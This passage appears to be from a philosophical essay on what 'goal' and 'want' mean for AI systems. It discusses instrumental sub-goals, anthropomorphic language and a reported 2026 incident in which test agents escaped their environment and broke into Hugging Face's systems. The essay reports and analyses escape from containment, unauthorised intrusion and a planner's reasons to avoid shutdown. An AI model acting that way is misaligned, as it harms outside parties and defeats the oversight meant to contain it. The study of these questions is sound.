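Caring may also affect how a system behaves. *Desire homuncularism* suggests that a system indifferent to its goals is more like a tool and easier to shut down safely, while one that really cares is more likely to fight for them. This is plausible, but caring isn't a premise in the arguments for instrumental convergence. A planner that scores every future by its present goal may have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't care about anything.

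Knowing where a goal came from can help predict what a system will do, even if it doesn't settle whose goal it is. *The Resource Frame* warns against a "creature frame", in which people expect intelligent systems to preserve themselves and resist constraints as animals do. Evolution selected animals for survival, but developers mostly select AI systems for other things, so any tendency towards self-preservation would have to come from the task, the training or the imitation of people.

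### Means that an imposed goal requires

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) accepts that people impose the goals of AI systems, but argues that sub-goals are a normal consequence. The argument starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak has its own source of growth, while a bed has none and gets its purpose from the people who make and use it. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed.

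The central idea is *hypothetical necessity*, which is what must be true for some end to be achieved. Someone who wants a house needs bricks or something like them, though nothing in the nature of bricks requires them to form a wall. In the same way, once someone gives the robot a parcel for the other side of the locked door, it needs a way through, whether or not a designer listed the key as a sub-goal.

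Fourie also allows that behaviour can look like a sub-goal by accident, although no goal required it. In an example from Aristotle, a man goes to the market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays a debt. Similarly, an unusual request, a gap in the training data and a server fault could together produce such behaviour. People may also impose different ends when they train, deploy and use a model, and these ends can conflict.

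Fourie concludes that developers should manage sub-goals as structural features of advanced AI systems, because sub-goals can't be removed like a bug. This is right if the goal and the surroundings stay the same, since a robot that loses one route to the key still needs to open the door. But leaving the door open would remove that need. Fourie's own suggestion, making systems plan less far ahead, works the same way by making resources and survival less necessary.

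"Necessary" is also often too strong. The robot could use a spare key or ask a passer-by to open the door, and extra money or computing power usually makes success more likely without being required. Even a strictly necessary means may never become a target, since a badly trained robot may just stand in front of the door.

### When a sub-goal is evidence of a goal

A sub-goal serves some further goal, so a system that really has a sub-goal also has that further goal. Philosophical accounts of goals differ on what this shows about the system.

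| Account | Is creating a sub-goal evidence of having a goal? |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Yes, if the system corrects its course towards the sub-goal |
| Dennett's interpretation | Yes, if ascribing the sub-goal improves our predictions |
| Shea's representation and unity | Yes, if an internal target directs the system's actions and fits with its other goals |
| Butlin and Dung on planning | Only if the system learned how the means leads to the end |
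| Fourie's imposed ends | Yes, but of a goal that people gave it |
| Shea's purposes of its own | No, since a system can create sub-goals for an imposed purpose |
| Cochrane's caring | No, since the system may not care about the goal that the sub-goal serves |

The General Problem Solver shows why the answers differ. It represented its sub-goal "robot has the key" as a target, but it does not meet Butlin and Dung's requirement because its programmers had supplied the table of means and ends. By contrast, on the feedback account a thermostat has a goal but never creates a sub-goal.

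Creating sub-goals is good evidence that a system is competent at pursuing a goal, but not that the goal is its own. A skilful agent adds and drops sub-goals according to what its assignment requires, so the better it does this, the more closely its behaviour depends on the goal someone gave it. A robot that keeps visiting the hook after the building has an automatic door is acting more independently, because the visits no longer serve anyone's aims. Cochrane asks for goals that do not depend on a human's goals, and these visits come closer to that than a well-planned delivery does. But few people would take them as a sign of a mind, and on Shea's account a goal is not the system's own merely because it departs from what people wanted.

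## Can the technical use be kept apart from the everyday one?

Programmers have to name the parts of their programs, and the names can mislead them. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) used the term "wishful mnemonics" for labels such as "GOAL" and "UNDERSTAND". Someone who labels a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" assumes that it understands before showing that it does, and is likely to be the first person fooled. McDermott suggested renaming the code "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it did some part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell (2021) quotes this warning in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* and thinks that AI research is still full of such labels.

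The General Problem Solver passes McDermott's test. If an engineer renames its entry "robot has the key" as G0034, the program still compares G0034 with the current situation and searches for actions that would reduce the difference. A badly trained robot fails the test if it ignores its "goal" input and walks to the same room every time, because only the label suggested a goal.

Researchers name what they find in a neural network only after it has been trained. A reader going by the name of the "next box" probe in the Sokoban network would expect the information it read to guide the network's moves, but changing that information had hardly any effect.

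McDermott's test works only if an engineer can isolate a part of the system and rename it. The test is less useful for a sentence such as "the agent wanted to finish its task", because most readers of such a sentence have no access to the system.

### Giving an old word a new definition

Physicists gave the everyday word "work" a technical meaning without much trouble. In physics, the work a force does is the force multiplied by the distance an object moves in the direction of that force. If the parcel robot lifts a 2-kilogram parcel by 1 metre, it does about 20 joules of work against gravity. If it then carries the parcel along a level corridor, its upward push does no work, because the parcel doesn't rise. A porter would find that carrying tiring, and nobody uses the physics definition to argue that porters shouldn't be paid for it.

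The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) tries something similar with "want" in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* In January 2025, his main argument against the risk was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill people, and he doubted that it had any. By October 2026, he put the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%". He means only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", which a system has as a result of training, and he explicitly excludes felt urges.

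Kolen Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, quotes and defends this definition. When a cat scratches at the door, people already say it wants to come in, without settling what the cat feels. "Want" also had meanings that didn't involve feeling long before computers. It meant "lack" in the 13th century and "need" in the 15th, and people can still say that a motor wants a tune-up.

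But when we say that a motor wants a tune-up or that a cat wants to come in, we expect only the cat to act on it, perhaps by trying the window if nobody opens the door. Gowers's definition fits the cat. A system that acts to remove people is dangerous whatever it feels, so the definition keeps the part of the meaning of "want" that matters most for safety.

Gowers's definition depends more on ordinary speech than the physicists' definition of work does. Anyone who knows the force and the distance can calculate the work without deciding whether to call it work. To apply Gowers's definition, you have to judge which behaviour it is "reasonable" to see as fulfilling aims, and "aim" is nearly a synonym for "goal". Most people would agree about the cat, but perhaps not about a thermostat. MacDermott and colleagues replaced some of this judgement with a formula but, as Rajcic and Søgaard objected,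 somebody still has to choose the target.

A clear definition also helps only if people stick to it. Cheung sets out Gowers's argument as a product of probabilities:

P(doom) = P(A | K, W) × P(K | W) × P(W)

W stands for AI having any wants, K for one of those wants being to kill people, and A for AI being able to kill them. The formula is correct under any definition of "wants", as long as W means the same thing each time it appears.

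Suppose, for illustration, that 100 possible AI systems all have wants in Gowers's sense. Only 20 have aims that last beyond a single assignment. Ten of those 20 want to kill people, and none of the other 80 do.

| Meaning of W | P(W) | P(K given W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants in Gowers's sense | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lasting aims | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gowers's sense for P(W), lasting aims for P(K given W) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

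The first two rows give the same result. In the third, someone uses a loose definition of wants to conclude that AI systems certainly have them, then estimates how dangerous wants are with a stricter definition in mind. This makes the result five times too high. Switching definitions the other way gives 0.02, which is five times too low.

Technical senses can also be confused with one another. Cheung argues that because training makes a model skilled at obtaining its reward, the model wants the reward in Gowers's sense. But Gowers's sense concerns the model's behaviour, while the reward is specified by developers. An agent that walks to red objects because all the doors in its training mazes were red shows a different aim from the one its reward specified. Whether a model wants its reward, even in Gowers's behavioural sense, depends on what it does when the reward no longer occurs together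 with the things that accompanied it in training.

### What the ordinary word brings with it

Researchers often defend their use of human terms for AI systems as shorthand. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said of the company's Go-playing program, "AlphaGo's goal is to beat the best human players not just mimic them." Melanie Mitchell grants that DeepMind's scientists know AlphaGo has no goals in the way humans do, but says such phrases can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems.

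Even an expert reader can't be sure what Hassabis's sentence refers to. It could be DeepMind's aim in building AlphaGo, the objective used in training, or the outcome that guides the program's moves during a game. A player who wanted to predict how AlphaGo would respond to a weak opponent would need to know which of these he meant.

*How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts (2025)*, a review of programs that keep records of their own reasoning, describes a proposal that a program's model of itself should use concepts from everyday psychology. The argument is that people will treat AI agents as human-like anyway, so a program whose model of itself matches human reasoning should be easier to predict and control. This reverses McDermott's advice, because the designer builds the part to fit its name. For example, a program with a part named "goal" should try another way when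 the first fails.

Language models create a difficulty that physicists never had with "work", because the everyday meaning of a word in a prompt can change what the model does. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", for instance, made it build better towers. *AnthroScore* (2024), a study of human-like language in research, points out that these systems often need prompts that treat them as if they could think and act. It calls this a "double bind" for researchers, who have to use human metaphors to get the best performance even though these metaphors encourage misconceptions.

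People could still keep such language out of their descriptions. An engineer can write "your goal is to deliver the parcel" in a prompt and "the agent received a delivery instruction" in a report. The report's wording matters because readers tend to hear a story about the system rather than how it was set up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4 got past a puzzle designed to block robots by hiring a human worker and claiming to have poor eyesight. Harari concluded that the system could manipulate people. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) goes back to the experiment's transcripts and calls this retelling "wildly misleading".

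### The dispute over the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on benchmark tasks got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's employees did not direct this and did not know about it for several days, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

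In *The rise and fall of agent civilizations*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) told the story as a history of three successive societies of agents, and named two of the agents Philip and Alexander. In Patel's account, agents "became giddy with excitement", "desperately wanted" things, and died trying to get them.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth called this "dangerously misleading" in a post that Marcus (2026) reprints in part in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth argues that the language distracts from OpenAI's poor containment and testing, may lead people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. In his view, agents don't feel, want, assume or work anything out, and follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope".

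In Seth's list, "giddy" describes a feeling, and no machine-learning definition of a goal justifies it. But "wanted" and "figured out" can describe behaviour alone, as "wants" does for Gowers, so an argument that the agents have no experiences doesn't show that these words are wrong.

The comparison with water leaves out what people usually mean by pursuing a goal. The parcel robot walks away from the door to fetch the key, whereas water never climbs a hill to get lower on the other side. No one wrote code to make the agents break into another company. OpenAI's programmers wrote the training procedure, which adjusted the weights that produced the agents' behaviour.

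*Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) quotes an addendum in which Patel replied to the critics. Patel argued that an alien species that organised itself this way would count as a civilisation, and that there is no value in refusing to speak of intention when people can't make sense of the behaviour without it. This is a good argument for "intention" but a weaker one for "giddy", since the agents' behaviour makes as much sense without the giddiness. Wright adds that the agents themselves used words such as "collective" and "sacrifice", but that human-like language is no evidence of conscious experience.

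#### Predictions from talk of goals

The economist Christian Catalini objected to Patel's account, saying that "the model did not want to escape", and blamed the race between AI companies. Catalini meant to reject human-like language, but in Gowers's sense his statement is also a claim about the agents' goals, and it may be true. If the agents were trying to complete their benchmark tasks, leaving the test environment was a means of doing so. This fits OpenAI's own description that its AI went to "extreme lengths" for a narrow purpose (NPR, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, 2026).

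Researchers could test the two possibilities in a securely closed copy of the environment where every task can be solved by ordinary means. Cheung reports an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the original tasks were impossible by mistake. If the agents wanted only to complete their tasks, they should stop looking for a way out once every task is solvable. If they kept looking, getting out would have become an aim in itself. Cheung also notes that early reports of the incident got the agents' motive wrong, and a description that can be wrong in this way has more content than a figure of speech.

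The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, also relies on prediction but defends a broader claim. Goedecke accepts that we could describe the agents either as working together to achieve their goals or as algorithms conditioned by training data. But Goedecke argues that the human-like description explains more, because it leads us to expect that agents will cooperate, divide into planners and workers, and sometimes argue or refuse. Someone who thinks of them only as computer programs needs a new explanation for each behaviour.

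None of this requires consciousness, according to Goedecke. People say that Amazon "wants" something although a company has no feelings, and that Hamlet wants justice although he is words on a page. Likewise, saying that the chess program Stockfish "is trying to protect its king" explains a move better than saying that it is multiplying numbers.

These examples support talk of goals more than the idea that AI agents are like people. Stockfish protects its king but is not human-like in any other respect. Treating agents as people can also produce bad predictions. As Cheung points out, someone might assume that an AI won't go to such lengths for a stupid test because no human would, an assumption the incident contradicted. Cheung therefore recommends "weak" anthropomorphism, which uses human terms to predict what a system will do, and rejects the "strong" kind, which takes the system to be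 human in every respect.

Goedecke's explanation also came after the behaviour was already public. It would be more convincing if people who used the human-like description did better than others at predicting the next experiment. Goedecke does point to writers who anticipated cooperative and self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009.

#### Design and intention

The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, and doesn't want to ban such language. Salvaggio takes this question from Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett also described a *design stance*, in which we predict what a system will do from what its designers made it for. Salvaggio uses "radical intentionalism" to mean treating the intentional stance as the only explanation worth having, and thinks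 it dominates the AI industry's descriptions of its own products.

Salvaggio's objection is partly political. If a company describes its model as an independent actor, people hold the machine accountable and overlook the company's design decisions. But Salvaggio also rejects a strict design stance that treats language models as fully predictable or their output as meaningless. A program whose text opens applications and executes code acts on the world whether or not it has intentions. Designers don't choose each output, but they set the range of possible outputs and the conditions under which the system may act.

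The design stance is most useful here if it covers what designers did as well as what they intended. No designer intended the agents to attack Hugging Face, so knowing the designers' intentions would not have helped anyone predict it. The designers' decisions were more informative. According to Cheung, the agents' training had made them very persistent, and the benchmark then gave many of them tasks that no honest method could solve. Anyone who knew both facts could have expected trouble, but could not have known what form it would take. Asking what would have counted as success for the agents helps to narrow that down.

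As Salvaggio says, the two stances answer different parts of the question. This is compatible with Goedecke's view that both descriptions fit the facts. The disagreement is over which questions people stop asking once they hear that the agents "wanted" something.

#### Blame

A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries into the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that words such as "rogue" could harm these investigations by focusing them on the models' behaviour instead of the environment OpenAI designed and its managers' decisions. Investigators could then end up making the company's defence for it.

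Goedecke thinks that whether an AI system has goals is unrelated to whether its developer is to blame for what it does. If a group of overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face as part of their project, we would blame OpenAI without needing to show that interns have no goals.

Goedecke is right about the logic, because an employer can be at fault for what employees who have their own goals do at work. But the interns would also bear some of the blame, and a company might fire them and present the matter as closed. Nguyen and colleagues are concerned with where investigators look, and a description that adds a second suspect could change that even if it excuses nobody.

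"Responsible" is ambiguous in a similar way to "goal". NPR reported that OpenAI said two of its most capable models were responsible for the attack. When an accident report says that worn brakes were responsible for a crash, readers ask who should have replaced them. When the cause is something people describe as wanting things, readers may not ask who should have prevented the harm. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same account of an incident, with "wanted" and "decided" in only one group's version, and asking each group whom it blames.

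In *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, Hurley (2026) found that people's positions in this dispute don't follow from where they work. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, wants researchers to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing". Henry Shevlin, also a philosopher there, warns of "insufficient anthropomorphism", because people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive and less intelligent than they are.

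The claim that an agent is "self-sacrificing" is partly testable. It implies that the agent would give up its own run to help others even if it could have continued, and researchers could check this by varying whether the agent had anything left to do. It also implies that the agent gave up something it cared about, which this kind of test could not settle.

### Which conclusions each sense supports

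The technical and everyday senses of "work" stay separate because physicists don't draw the everyday conclusions about tiredness or pay when they use the word. We can test "goal" in the same way. When we hear that a person has a goal, we usually expect them to try another way if the first is blocked, to stop once they achieve the goal, and to still have it tomorrow if they haven't. We also assume that they feel some desire for it and are responsible for what they do to achieve it.

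| Conclusion | Goal written down by people | Goal shown in behaviour | Goal represented inside the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will try other means if blocked | No | Yes, for obstacles like those already tested | Only if the representation controls its actions |
| It will stop when done | Only if the goal has a limit and the system follows it | Only if it has stopped in similar cases | Only if it checks for completion and acts on the result |
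| It will have the same goal tomorrow | No | Only if observations cover different times and assignments | Only if something preserves the representation |
| It feels desire | No | No | No |
| It bears responsibility | No | No | No |

**Trying other means.** The conclusion that a system will try other means when one is blocked carries over best from ordinary speech. Most people want to know this when they ask whether an agent really has a goal, and an engineer can check it by locking a door or hiding a key. The result applies only to obstacles of the same kind. A chess program that overcomes every defence does nothing when its opponent turns over the board, whereas a person who wanted to win would at least object. A reward function or a prompt alone does not support the conclusion, because the system may have learned something else.

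We expect people to stop once they have achieved a goal. Someone who wants a cup of tea doesn't keep boiling water to make sure they have had one. Yudkowsky's definition of a task supports the same expectation for an AI system, but the other technical senses don't. Someone told only that the broom's goal was to fill the cauldron would not have expected a flood.

In everyday use, a goal usually persists over time. Someone who wants to become a nurse will probably still want to next week. A goal-conditioned robot, by contrast, has whatever goal its user supplies on each run, and a language-model agent may have no trace of yesterday's request unless the surrounding software saved it. A pattern that recurs across many agents, like Patel's successive civilisations, doesn't show that any one of them kept a goal, because agents with the same training may respond to the same kind of task in the same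 way.

None of the three senses supports or rules out the conclusion that a system feels desire. Seth is confident that AI agents have no experiences, while Goedecke thinks philosophy can't settle the matter. Both would have to argue from something other than the agents' pursuit of goals, because the parcel robot would find the spare key whether or not it felt desire.

**Bearing responsibility.** Cats pursue goals, but we don't hold them responsible for breaking a vase. With a person, we usually also ask whether they understood what they were doing and could have acted otherwise. A sense of "goal" that covers the parcel robot requires neither, so saying "the agent had the goal of completing the task" doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame. Investigators would do better to start by identifying who wrote the goal, chose the training and set up the test.

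In everyday use, we also expect someone with a goal to pursue it with a sense of proportion. A manager who asks an assistant to get a parcel through a locked door doesn't add that breaking the door down is too much, because the assistant has other aims and weighs them against this one. None of the three technical senses supports that expectation, although Shea's requirement that an agent trade off its goals in a stable way comes closer. The people in Cheung's example who thought that no AI would go so far for a mere test were expecting the same sense of proportion.

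A writer can therefore use "goal" for an AI system and avoid most of the unwanted conclusions by stating the one the evidence supports. For example, "The agent wanted the key" could become "The agent looked for the key in three places and stopped looking when someone opened the door." An engineer learns more from the longer sentence, and other readers have less reason to imagine a feeling.

### Objectives and purposes in European law

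European Union lawmakers dealt with the problem by using two terms. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "explicit or implicit objectives", and separately defines an *intended purpose* as the use for which the provider intends the system. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on this definition describe objectives as internal to the system and the intended purpose as external to it. In their example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help a particular department with its work.

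Under the guidelines, explicit objectives are those that developers encode directly, for example as a reward to maximise. Implicit objectives are those that people can infer from a system's behaviour, and they may come from its training data. In law, "objective" is therefore still ambiguous, because it covers both goals people write down and goals shown in behaviour. But the law does distinguish a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is what its provider meant it for. The Act also places its duties on people and organisations, whatever the system's objectives are. If a company sold the key-collecting agent as a way to open chests, the agent's implicit objective would differ from its intended purpose, and the company would still be the provider.
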